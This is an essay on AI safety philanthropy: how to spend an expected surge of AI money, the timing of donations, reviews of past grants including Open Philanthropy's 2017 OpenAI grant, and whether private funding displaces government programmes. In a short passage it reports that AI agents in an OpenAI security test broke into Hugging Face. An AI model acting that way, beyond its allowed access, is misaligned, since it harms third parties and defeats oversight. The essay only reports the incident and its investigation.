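People outside AI safety are having the same argument on a larger scale. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, compared the expected inflow with existing organisations. An inflow of $50 billion a year would pay for 100 GiveWells, or for 5,000 think tanks the size of the Institute for Progress, which spends about $10 million a year. Ransohoff accepts that American charities could take another $50 billion, since they already receive about $600 billion a year, but she doubts whether there are enough projects that these donors would want to fund.

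Allardice is more pessimistic about the projects that do exist. He distinguishes between whether a charity can spend more and whether more spending will help. In Kenya, a programme that hired teachers on contract raised test scores when a nonprofit ran it, but had no detectable effect when the government ran it nationally. Other good programmes are small. The Against Malaria Foundation spends $100 million to $150 million a year on mosquito nets, and it estimates that the remaining worldwide funding gap is in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

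The Center for Global Development (CGD), a research institute that studies poverty, disagrees. CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* proposes sending the money through very large existing organisations. Disbursements from the World Bank's trust funds, for example, rose 42% in one year, to $26.6 billion in 2025. Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, could use $4 billion to $5 billion on malaria vaccination alone by 2030. CGD concedes that building new organisations "will inevitably be slow", and its authors disclose ties to some of the groups they recommend.

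GiveDirectly provides evidence for both sides of this dispute. CGD cites GiveDirectly's claim that it could grow from about $100 million of international spending in 2024 to $1.4 billion within a few years. If that means four years, its spending would have to nearly double every year, and its chief executive thinks one year of very fast growth almost broke the organisation. Another post in CGD's series, *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education*, accepts that difficulty scaling holds back organisations that deliver services.

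Leaders of ordinary American charities are also more optimistic. In *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026) point to MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $26 billion in large, unrestricted gifts since 2019. They say the Center for Effective Philanthropy followed the results for three years, and 90% of recipients reported benefits such as stronger finances and bigger programmes. This is good evidence that sudden large gifts don't usually wreck a charity, but weaker evidence that the money did much good, because the recipients were describing their own success. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz also help run a job-training charity that wants gifts of this kind.

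Much of the optimistic case doesn't apply to existential risk. CGD can cite a price of $44 to treat a severely malnourished child at scale, and large agencies already know how to provide the treatment. Nobody can put a price on a unit of reduced AI risk, and no safety organisation is nearly as large as Gavi. The case applies better to pandemic work, because donors can buy large quantities of physical goods such as protective equipment and systems that detect new germs.

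Scott's record is more relevant because established groups such as METR and Redwood resemble the charities she supported. They can probably use large gifts without collapsing, but there aren't many such groups.

Allardice says that museum endowments and political advertising are easy to spend money on, but that this is not evidence of impact. The same applies to computing, which can absorb almost any sum and so tempts funders with too much money. He also warns that large advocacy campaigns often provoke organised opposition. A donor who responds to a shortage of AI policy groups by multiplying one group's budget could provoke such opposition.

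### When waiting pays

A donor who can't find enough good projects this year can invest the money and give it later. Whether that is wise depends on the investment's return and on how much other donors give in the meantime.

Suppose the value of one more dollar falls as the field's total funding *F* rises, in proportion to *F*^−η. When η is 1, doubling the total halves the value of an extra dollar. A donor who waits a year earns a return *r* and has 1 + *r* dollars for each one held back. If total funding goes from *F*₀ this year to *F*₁ next year, waiting pays only when

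1 + *r* > (*F*₁/*F*₀)^η.

AI safety funding is expected to grow from about $0.57 billion in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026, 3.25 times as much. If η is 1, a donor who held money back in 2025 needed a return of 225% to do as much good by giving it in 2026. At a more normal return of 7%, each dollar held back does only a third as much good as it would have done a year earlier.

This assumes that the list of projects stayed the same, so that all the new money went to worse and worse ideas. But new organisations and better plans give the money more places to go. If the amount of good work available at each level of quality grows by a factor *k*, the rule becomes

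1 + *r* > [(*F*₁/*F*₀)/*k*]^η.

The table gives the return a donor needed between 2025 and 2026 under different assumptions.

| | No new projects | Twice as many | Three times as many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| η = 0.5 | 80% | 27% | 4% |
| η = 1 | 225% | 62% | 8% |
| η = 2 | 953% | 163% | 17% |

If good projects had tripled, waiting would have been close to a fair bet with η at 1. They almost certainly didn't triple in a year, because organisations take too long to double, but they did increase. Multi-year commitments also overstate the growth in funding somewhat. A required return between 50% and 150% seems more realistic than 225%, and almost no safe investment offers that much.

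But a donor deciding at the end of 2026 needs to know how funding and projects will grow in 2027. If funding grows by 50% and projects by 30%, the donor's money must earn 15% for waiting to break even. If funding stays flat while projects grow by 30%, each dollar becomes more valuable, so waiting is better even with no return. *What if the third wave is a puddle?* predicts much smaller growth than Ransohoff does. In the Asterisk conversation *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger warned that the range of possible outcomes is very wide.

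Coefficient Giving has still acted on the expectation of more money. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, reports that Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health grants, from roughly 2,000 to 1,000 times the value of a dollar, so that grantees could grow before other donors arrive. A funder that accepts grants half as good today must expect the money to do even less good later, or expect today's grants to make later ones better.

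The formula leaves out the second reason. A group that receives money now can spend two years hiring and learning to manage a larger staff, and so use the next donor's money better. The formula therefore understates the value of early gifts to organisations that want to grow, though not the value of buying something that will be just as easy to buy in 2028.

### Kaufman's case for giving early

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics early, usually donates half his income. In December 2025, he was considering donating some of his savings as well, because he expected many Anthropic employees to start giving soon.

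Kaufman imagined a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now, bringing the two budgets to $1.2 million and $10 million, or split it evenly, bringing them to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 raises this year's budget by 9% or next year's by 1%. With η at 1, it does nearly nine times as much good if given this year.

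He knew that Anthropic might fail, that its staff might be unable to sell shares for a long time, or that they might prefer other causes. The first two risks have mostly gone. Anthropic floated in November 2026, earlier than the median date of June 2027 that a prediction market gave at the time. The flotation also means that the period in which early money is scarce may be nearly over.

The third doubt still matters, and it affects some causes far more than others. If Anthropic's staff favour technical safety research over campaigns for a pause in AI development, *F* will rise steeply for the research but barely change for the campaigns, so a donor who cares about the campaigns has much less reason to hurry. The growth rate in the formula should therefore be for the work the donor wants to fund rather than for AI safety as a whole.

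### Trammell's case for patience, and short timelines

The economist Philip Trammell has made the most developed case for waiting. Investors earn interest partly because most people prefer benefits now to equal benefits later. A donor who cares equally about people at all times can take advantage of this by investing now and giving later. At a real return of 5%, $1 million becomes about $11.5 million in 50 years and $130 million in 100. If the cost of doing good rises more slowly than the investment, the donor achieves more by waiting.

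Other donors' impatience strengthens the argument for giving later, because they concentrate their money on the present and leave the future underfunded. In the simplest version of Trammell's model, the impatient funders spend first and the patient funder gives nothing until later.

Kaufman's example compares only two years, so it doesn't answer this. If the AI money peaks in 2028 and falls by 2040, a patient donor might do best to wait until 2040, skipping both the year when money is scarce and the years when it is plentiful. By then the donor would also know more about which approaches to AI safety had worked.

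Waiting that long makes sense only if the money will still be useful. Let *h* be the chance each year that it stops being useful for its purpose, because a catastrophe has happened, the danger from AI has passed, or the donor has lost interest or lost the money. Waiting a year then pays when

(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) > [(*F*₁/*F*₀)/*k*]^η.

If funding and projects grow at the same rate, the right-hand side is 1. With a return of 7%, the donor breaks even when *h* is about 6.5% a year, or 49% over ten years. A donor who thinks the outcome of AI is more likely than not to be settled within a decade should therefore give now, even if no wave of new money comes. A donor who puts the yearly risk at 1% should wait, and can expect the money to do almost 1.8 times as much good after ten years.

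Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist and critic of large-scale philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion in his conversation with Berger. He argued that if the new donors believe AI will bring abundance within ten or twenty years, they should spend much faster, because fewer causes will need charity afterwards. Coefficient Giving is hedging, with one team planning for transformative AI within the next few years and the others working across a range of possible dates.

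People who expect advanced AI soon do have one good reason to keep some money back. Resolution plans to use AI systems for part of its research. If such systems improve enough, a donor in 2029 may be able to buy useful safety research by paying for computing, without waiting for anybody to hire and train staff. The field could then use much more money just when the work was most urgent. A reserve held in AI shares might also be worth most at that point, which is close to Jaan Tallinn's reason for investing in AI companies. But people will still have to direct and check the research, so the reserve will be of little use unless donors have already paid to build organisations that can do that.

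Dimagi, which interviewed Allardice on its podcast, reports that he advises newly wealthy people to give away a tenth of their net worth in the first year. For someone with $5 million, that is $500,000, enough for two of Project Tailwind's smallest grants. This is a sensible start, but continuing at that pace would be slow for anyone who expects advanced AI soon. A donor who gave away a tenth of their remaining money every year and earned 7% on the rest would still have more than two thirds of the original fortune after ten years.

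## What past grants achieved

Grants to reduce existential risk are meant to prevent a disaster, but a decade without one is almost no evidence that they worked. Suppose some grants cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, which would be an enormous achievement. The chance of getting through ten years safely would rise only from 90.4% to 91.4%, so a safe decade would be almost as likely without the grants.

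No published study appears to have measured how much any grant lowered the chance of extinction. Evaluators instead use indirect measures, such as papers published, people trained, laws influenced or organisations still running. All of these can improve while the risk stays the same. Researchers may publish papers that nobody uses, and a training course may send its graduates to companies that make AI more capable. Legislators might have passed a law anyway, and some groups survive because they are good at raising money. The few existing reviews mostly cover whether grantees did what they promised.

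### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed two rounds of grants at least two years after the fund made them. He briefly searched Google and two forums for each grantee. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest and judged the other 23.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
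| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing but possibly right for a fund that takes risks. The rate in his table is slightly higher. Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. If all six grants with little information also succeeded, 74% of the grants would be successes. When Sempere followed up on some of the grantees he couldn't find online, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

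These ratings depend on what the evaluator expected. The fund gave $50,000 to Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. According to its organiser, the grant kept the hub open until 2020, after which it covered its own costs and moved online. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, though he thought the case for the hub's impact had changed little in three years. The hub's survival is weak evidence that it reduced any risk.

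Most of the grants came from a round that grew suddenly when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the managers to reopen applications for two weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) reports $875,150 for 21 grantees. The sudden growth could have made the results worse than those of a round planned at that size, but Sempere's summary doesn't compare the early applicants with the late ones.

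Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. This is a good reason to fund people with a track record, but a fund that relies too much on track records will favour people who can afford to start without pay.

The evaluator kept most of his verdicts private, because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Some of the fund's members told him the private version was at least somewhat useful, but outsiders can't check it. The fund had also changed a good deal by 2021, so its early results are a poor guide to its later ones.

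### Manifund's scored projects

Manifund tested a different kind of evaluation with an impact market, in which investors pay for a project at the start and receive a share of any money a later funder awards for its results. Whoever judges the results has to put a value on them, preferably in dollars.

In *Austin's Scores*, Austin estimated the value of a group of forecasting projects. He had a stake in the market as an investor. Almost all the value he found came from three projects: OPTIC, a forecasting competition for students; Manifolio, a tool for deciding how much to bet; and the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts.

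Austin had misjudged two of the three projects when they applied. He had thought OPTIC was very promising, but he doubted that anyone promoting Manifolio's mathematical approach to betting would finish a product, and the Base Rate Times seemed to him either a scam or far too ambitious. He thought the investors, including himself, had not been very good at picking the winners.

He thought any of his dollar values could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Errors of that size can only reverse the order of two projects whose scores are less than four times apart, so the ranking is more reliable than the values. He also felt his scores were biased towards what each project had cost, which would make the results look more even than they were. If anything, this strengthens his finding that a few projects dominated.

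The exercise is only modest evidence about the grants' effect on existential risk. Austin found that much of the judging depended on whether people had delivered what they promised. Evaluators can count a forecasting website's readers, but they have no similar measure for a theory about controlling advanced AI until somebody tries to use it.

### What would have happened anyway

A grant may have contributed little to a project's success. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to estimate how much difference its funding made in the first round of Effective Altruism Grants in 2017, which chose 22 candidates from 722 applications. Its staff guessed that about a quarter of the projects would not have happened at all without the programme, and that the other grantees would have spent less time on their projects while they looked for different funding, took paid work or went into debt.

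If those other projects would have managed 70% of the work anyway, the money added

25% + (75% × 30%) = 47.5%

of the work that the grantees did. The 70% is only an illustration, and the quarter is a funder's guess about its own grants. One of the assessors was also an applicant, though the team kept him out of discussions of his own case.

A better test would compare people who won grants with similar people who didn't, but no funder in this field appears to have published one. The platform grantmaking.ai could provide both groups, because most of the applications its reviewers endorsed in 2026 got no money from the round. Somebody could follow the funded and unfunded applicants for two years, recording what each produced and any money they found elsewhere. The comparison would be fairer if the platform had drawn lots among the endorsed applications, because reviewers presumably chose the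 ones they liked best.

Much of the evidence on what past grants achieved currently comes from individual cases. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, or about 963,000 in total. If the fund paid $39,000 in each of those years, each view cost about 8 cents.

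But Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, and he would probably have made some of the videos anyway. If half the views would have happened without the fund, each extra view cost about 16 cents. That is still cheap, but as Sempere points out, the videos' value depends on whether they led anyone to become a researcher or donor, or changed society more broadly.

Redwood Research received much more money. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood investigated the breach while funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is about half of the two-year award of more than $70 million, so both figures may describe the same grant.

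An investigation of a real attack is a more concrete result than a count of papers. But METR also investigated the attack, so the public would have had an independent account without Redwood. Redwood added a second set of investigators, which is valuable when the evidence comes from the company under scrutiny. Earlier funders helped build the team, so they share the credit with recent ones.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

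The field's most disputed grant, also one of its oldest, was to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) recommended $30 million, split equally over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work.

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a much broader partnership. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its influence on OpenAI rather than from the work the money paid for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for both alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

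Open Philanthropy believed that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It also thought a close relationship with OpenAI would help it respond to events it couldn't predict. It was willing to pay a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI was eight times the size of the three-year, $3.75 million grant described in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). Open Philanthropy usually hesitated to supply too much of a group's budget, but it worried less about this with OpenAI, which had other large donors.

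Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. Such ties can give a funder better information, but they make its judgement of a project less independent.

#### What followed

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and the following year OpenAI created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, according to AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*. Microsoft then invested $1 billion. OpenAI argues in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that donations could never have paid for the computing it needed. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years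 before. OpenAI wrote the letter to defend its structure, but few would dispute that its costs had grown beyond what ordinary donations could cover.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, she and other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all OpenAI employees backed Altman, and he returned within days. Toner left the board, so any influence the grant had secured there was probably gone less than seven years after the first payment.

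OpenAI kept growing. Jacobs, in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails, AGI governance*, values its for-profit arm at about $852 billion in 2026. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, more than 4,000 times Good Ventures' grant. Good Ventures owns none of that stake because its money was a gift.

#### The charge that it sped up the race

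Critics think the grant hastened the development of dangerous AI, but they disagree about how. An early objection, made by Hoffman (2017) in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, was that the grant publicly endorsed OpenAI. Hoffman treated the $30 million as a nominal sum for OpenAI and the support of a leading AI safety funder as the real benefit. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's endorsement could have encouraged people worried about AI risk to work at OpenAI, including on making its models more capable.

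The grant probably mattered more than Hoffman assumed, because OpenAI received so little of the $1 billion its founders had announced. If the roughly $90 million from donors other than Musk includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI received. Without that money, OpenAI might have had to cut back its early research or accept worse terms from investors.

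But OpenAI already existed before the grant and might have raised the money elsewhere. Without the grant, it might also have turned to investors sooner and created its for-profit company earlier. After Microsoft's investment, $30 million was a small part of its resources. So it is hard to believe that the money alone sped up AI by years, though the effect of the endorsement could have lasted longer.

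Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel before the board tried to remove Altman. He accepted that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He stressed that the grant had bought a part in OpenAI's early decisions, so people could think badly of OpenAI and still approve of the grant.

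The disagreement comes down to a comparison of two effects. Let *p* be the chance that OpenAI builds the AI that matters most, and *d* the amount by which the partnership lowers the risk in that case. Let *a* be the number of months by which the grant hastens such AI, and *h* the risk added by each month of lost preparation. The grant lowers the total risk if

*p* × *d* > *a* × *h*.

Suppose *p* is 25%, *d* is 0.4 percentage points and *h* is 0.1 percentage points a month. The grant then did more good than harm only if it hastened dangerous AI by less than one month. Someone who looks only at the $30 million may estimate a speedup of days, while someone who counts every worried researcher who joined OpenAI may estimate many months. Nobody has measured the grant's benefit or its harm.

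Open Philanthropy's forecast that OpenAI would become one of the most important companies in AI looks very good, and many people would have called it far-fetched at the time. Its method of influencing the company looks much weaker, because the board could not make Altman's removal last. Karnofsky may have achieved a lot in private before then, but outsiders have little evidence of it.

Open Philanthropy planned to review its three-year grant to OpenAI informally every year and in more depth at the end. It wanted to know whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. No such review seems to be public, though Karnofsky's duties as a board member may limit what he can disclose.

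Coefficient Giving says its staff have spent more than a decade learning from the results of their grants and from private information about grantees. Other donors can't learn from those lessons without seeing them, however good they may be. A reader who commented on its job advert in May 2026 wrote that the OpenAI grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for public reflection on what went wrong. That is a fair request given the size of the grant and the family ties behind it, even if the grant was a good bet.

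### When a few grants matter most

Austin's scores fit a common belief among funders that a few grants produce most of the value. In AI safety, the evidence for this belief is weaker than its popularity suggests. Sempere's categories can't test it because they record whether a grant beat expectations, but not by how much. A grant that did twice as much good as expected and one that did 1,000 times as much would both be in the top category.

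If a few grants produce most of the value, small reviews can badly mislead. Suppose 100 projects receive $50,000 each. Three produce 100 units of value each, another 20 produce 5 units each, and the other 77 produce nothing. Those three projects account for 300 of the 400 units. A reviewer who studies ten projects at random has a 73% chance of missing all three and concluding that the programme achieved very little.

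Strict vetting can also miss the best projects. If a tougher review rejects 50 of the worthless projects but also one of the best three, the funder makes 49 grants instead of 100 and gets 300 units of value instead of 400. The average grant improves from 4 units to about 6. If the funder has many similar projects waiting, it should use the tougher review and spend the savings on them. If it has run out of projects, it loses a quarter of the value to save $2.55 million that it can't use well. Funders who say that AI safety has more money than good projects should therefore be more willing to back an applicant who seems odd, as Manifolio's applicant did to Austin.

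That argument fails when a grant could do great harm, because the worst results may be as extreme as the best. The OpenAI grant may be an example, but more vetting might not have changed the decision. Open Philanthropy visited the office, spoke to OpenAI's leaders and consulted other AI labs and safety groups. It also expected that the two organisations might disagree later. The last yearly payment was due long before the board's fight with Altman, so Open Philanthropy had no money left to withhold by then.

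## Whether private money replaces, precedes or attracts public money

A successful grant may still have paid for work that a government would soon have funded. Private money can replace public money if officials see that a problem already has a funder and spend their budget elsewhere. It can also come first, while officials are still ignoring the problem, or attract public money by showing that useful work is possible.

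### Why governments leave gaps

Protection from extinction is a global public good. Nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's safety takes nothing away from anyone else's. Each country benefits from what other countries spend, so each has a reason to spend too little.

Suppose a $1 billion programme would bring the world $20 billion of benefits, spread evenly over everyone alive. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so Americans would get about $800 million of the benefits. Britain has less than 1%, so its people would get under $200 million. Neither government would pay for the programme alone if it counted only the benefits to its own people, even though the programme is worth 20 times its cost.

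Elections further weaken governments' incentive to prepare for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, about 24 in 25 governments that prepare for it will finish a four-year term before it happens, with no visible benefit to show voters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although it estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters will probably give even less credit for preventing an existential catastrophe, which, unlike floods and storms, they have never seen.

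Research agency officials who must defend a grant to reviewers, auditors and legislators usually prefer proposals with earlier results and clear milestones. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) suggested that governments and companies may lack enough incentive to deal with unlikely, highly uncertain risks whose harm would be widely shared.

A billionaire's personal share of the benefit is also tiny, so private giving to these causes depends on donors who care about other people or enjoy giving. Economists have found that the difference between these two motives matters a great deal.

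### The theory of crowding out

Crowding out happens when one funder's money leads others to give less. When it leads them to give more, economists call it crowding in.

Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian set out the standard theory in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). They assumed that donors care only about what they spend on themselves and the total the cause receives. In that case, moving money from one donor to another doesn't change the total, as long as nobody loses more than they were giving. Taxing the donors to fund the cause doesn't change it either, because each donor cuts their gift by the amount of the tax.

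Suppose Carla and Dev have $9 million each. Each wants to maximise

ln *x* + ln *G*,

where *x* is what that donor keeps and *G* is the total the cause receives. Each then gives until what they keep equals that total. They give $3 million each, keep $6 million each, and the cause gets $6 million. If the government taxes each of them $1 million and spends it on the cause, they give $2 million each. They still keep $6 million, and the cause still gets $6 million.

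James Andreoni changed one assumption in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). In his model, people also get a "warm glow" from their own gift, which paying a tax doesn't give them. Suppose Carla and Dev now maximise

ln *x* + ½ ln *G* + ¼ ln *g*,

where *g* is the donor's own gift. I chose these weights so that they still give $3 million each when the government does nothing.

| Situation | Each donor gives | Government adds | Cause receives | Crowding out |
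| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No government money | $3M | $0 | $6M | – |
| $1M tax on each donor | $2M | $2M | $6M | 100% |
| $2M from other taxpayers | $2.33M | $2M | $6.67M | 67% |
| $1M tax on each donor, with warm glow | $2.39M | $2M | $6.78M | 61% |

Crowding out also stops once donors have cut their giving to zero. In the first model, if the government taxed Carla and Dev $4 million each, they would give nothing, and the cause would get $8 million.

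Many donors in this field probably fit the first model better than most donors do, because they care mainly about results. If a government started paying for one kind of safety research, these donors would quickly move their money elsewhere. Their money would still help, provided the next project was nearly as good.

The same reasoning can apply to a government, but a government that spends nothing on a problem can't spend less. In that case, private money can only delay the first public programme or bring it forward. Once a programme has a regular budget, officials can cut the budget when donors arrive.

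### What the estimates measure

Most researchers have studied how donors respond to government money. In a 1989 study of American public radio, Bruce Kingma found that an extra dollar of government support reduced private gifts by about 13.5 cents. Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) found a reduction of about 75 cents across more than 8,000 charities. Most of that drop came from charities fundraising less after they won a grant, rather than from donors deciding their gifts were no longer needed.

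Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined many such results in a 2017 review. In experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced giving by 64 cents on average. In studies of real donations, it increased giving by 6 cents. Participants in a typical experiment learn exactly what the government has contributed, which real donors rarely know. But charities that win grants may also be better at attracting donors, which would make real-world crowding out look smaller than it is.

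Researchers have much less evidence on how governments respond to donors. In *Does the Government Free Ride?* (1994), Elizabeth Becker and Cotton Lindsay found that states cut their support for public colleges by roughly a dollar for each dollar donated. Garth Heutel (2014) used American charities' tax returns to test both how government grants affect donations and how donations affect grants. He found strong evidence that government grants attracted donations, perhaps because a grant signals that a charity is good. Donations appeared to reduce government grants, but the effect was not statistically significant.

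Neither study closely matches existential risk. Legislators can cut funding for public colleges because colleges have an established place in state budgets, whereas AI safety had no such place until recently.

### AI safety before governments arrived

In a February 2014 survey, Open Philanthropy found only a few small organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general, with budgets totalling a few million dollars a year. The two largest were MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1.1 million each. Open Philanthropy guessed that some government bodies also worked on several of these risks, but it didn't know how much they spent.

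The survey was brief and relied mainly on conversations with Carl Shulman and Seth Baum, who both worked for organisations on its list. It also left out groups that worked on a single risk. Still, a government could hardly have been planning to fund MIRI's research in 2014, so donors probably replaced very little public money then.

#### The National Science Foundation

The clearest claim that private money attracted public money concerns the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which NSF issued in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, invited proposals for research on making AI systems safe. The programme was to spend $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it.

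The forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* says the announcement followed a year of negotiation and calls Open Philanthropy's support "essential to creating this opportunity". This directly credits private money with making the programme possible, but the claim comes from a supporter of the programme rather than from NSF. NSF describes the programme as a partnership but does not say what the agency would have done alone.

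If the claim is right and the $5 million was the whole private share, each private dollar attracted three public ones. However, NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. The programme's $10 million a year is about 1.4% of that, so the public share was probably money for other computing research rather than new money.

The grant's value then depends on what NSF would otherwise have funded. If that work was 60% as useful as safety research, moving $15 million to safety research was worth an extra $6 million of it, so the $5 million grant achieved as much as $11 million would have. A donor who cares only about existential risk might count ordinary computing research as worthless and credit the grant with the full $20 million.

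Much of the safety research NSF funded had little to do with existential risk. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, and only two of its project summaries deal explicitly with generative AI. Others concern self-driving cars, robots and power systems. This work may produce methods that are useful for more advanced AI, but a funder of existential-risk work would probably have chosen different projects. NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

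#### Britain's AI Security Institute

Private donors funded some of the AI expertise that the British government later used. In April 2023, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The taskforce's 11 technical partners included OpenMined, which builds tools for sharing data safely; ARC Evals, which later became METR; and the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

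Without these groups, the taskforce would have had fewer experienced people to call on. Donors' earlier grants therefore helped, but they probably affected what the taskforce could do more than whether it existed. The government announced the £100 million five months after the release of ChatGPT, when many governments suddenly became interested in AI.

Two years later, private funders instead joined a project led by a government body. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project in July 2025, with more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The AI Security Institute leads the project, and its first backers included Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Canadian institutions and other British public bodies. The government invited more philanthropists to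 join.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the coalition's total funding at £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI had added £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was among the other new backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists its gift as $7.5 million.

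In this case a government programme attracted private and company money. Manifund notes that nobody has published what each of the other backers gave, so the public share of the £27 million is unknown. It is also unclear what the private backers would have funded instead. If the Tactical Opportunities Fund would otherwise have given the same amount to independent researchers, its contribution changed who chose the projects but not how much money the field had.

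UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each if the awards used the whole £27 million. Private donors could fund some of the other 41, which had already passed a first expert review. The institute could help by asking those applicants for permission to share their proposals.

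Public funding plans can also change. In February the government said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had turned down private money to wait for the second round would have had to look for funding again.

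#### AI Forge

AI Forge, the newest American programme, has no documented link to private donors. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a programme to study how AI systems work internally, how to keep them under control and how to make them resistant to attack. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that Britain announced its project a week later. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and NSF announced AI Forge in June 2026.

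DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme with a public-goods argument, arguing that companies leave the problems it targets "underfunded and under-explored" because they have no immediate commercial payoff. It says the programme drew on the Action Plan, conversations with the people who wrote it, and a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

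Donors may still have influenced DARPA indirectly, by helping to fund ideas that officials later adopted. One of DARPA's challenges is to build secure environments for AI agents that may not be trustworthy, and Redwood Research developed a similar approach years earlier with donors' money. DARPA's list of sources doesn't show such an influence, however.

The public money is still modest. The Department of War puts AI Forge at $40 million in an announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. That is 4% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026, and the $40 million may cover several years. NSF said the nonprofit-run forum that will fund projects would launch in summer 2026. In October, DARPA's *AI Forge* page reported nearly 130 responses to its request for information but still described the forum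 as forthcoming.

AI Forge also serves military needs, which only partly overlap with the aims of existential-risk donors. Better tools for detecting when an AI system goes wrong could be useful everywhere. But if they make armed forces willing to give AI more control over weapons, some of these donors would consider the programme harmful. Donors therefore can't assume that public spending labelled AI safety always reduces the need for their own giving by the same amount.

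### Asteroids

In the search for dangerous asteroids, donors tried to do a government's job on a government's scale. Astronauts and scientists set up the B612 Foundation in 2002 to protect the Earth from asteroid impacts. In 2012 it announced Sentinel, a donor-funded infrared space telescope estimated to cost about $450 million. NASA agreed to help with communications and technical advice.

B612 raised only a small fraction of the money it needed for Sentinel and missed project deadlines. NASA ended its agreement with B612 in 2015, and B612 later gave up on Sentinel and turned to other work, including software for tracking asteroids.

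NASA is now building its own infrared telescope for the purpose, NEO Surveyor. In 2022 it approved a budget of $1.2 billion and promised a launch by June 2028. The history doesn't support the idea that B612 shamed NASA into acting. Congress had already told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, and scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were proposing an earlier version of NEO Surveyor several years before B612 announced Sentinel.

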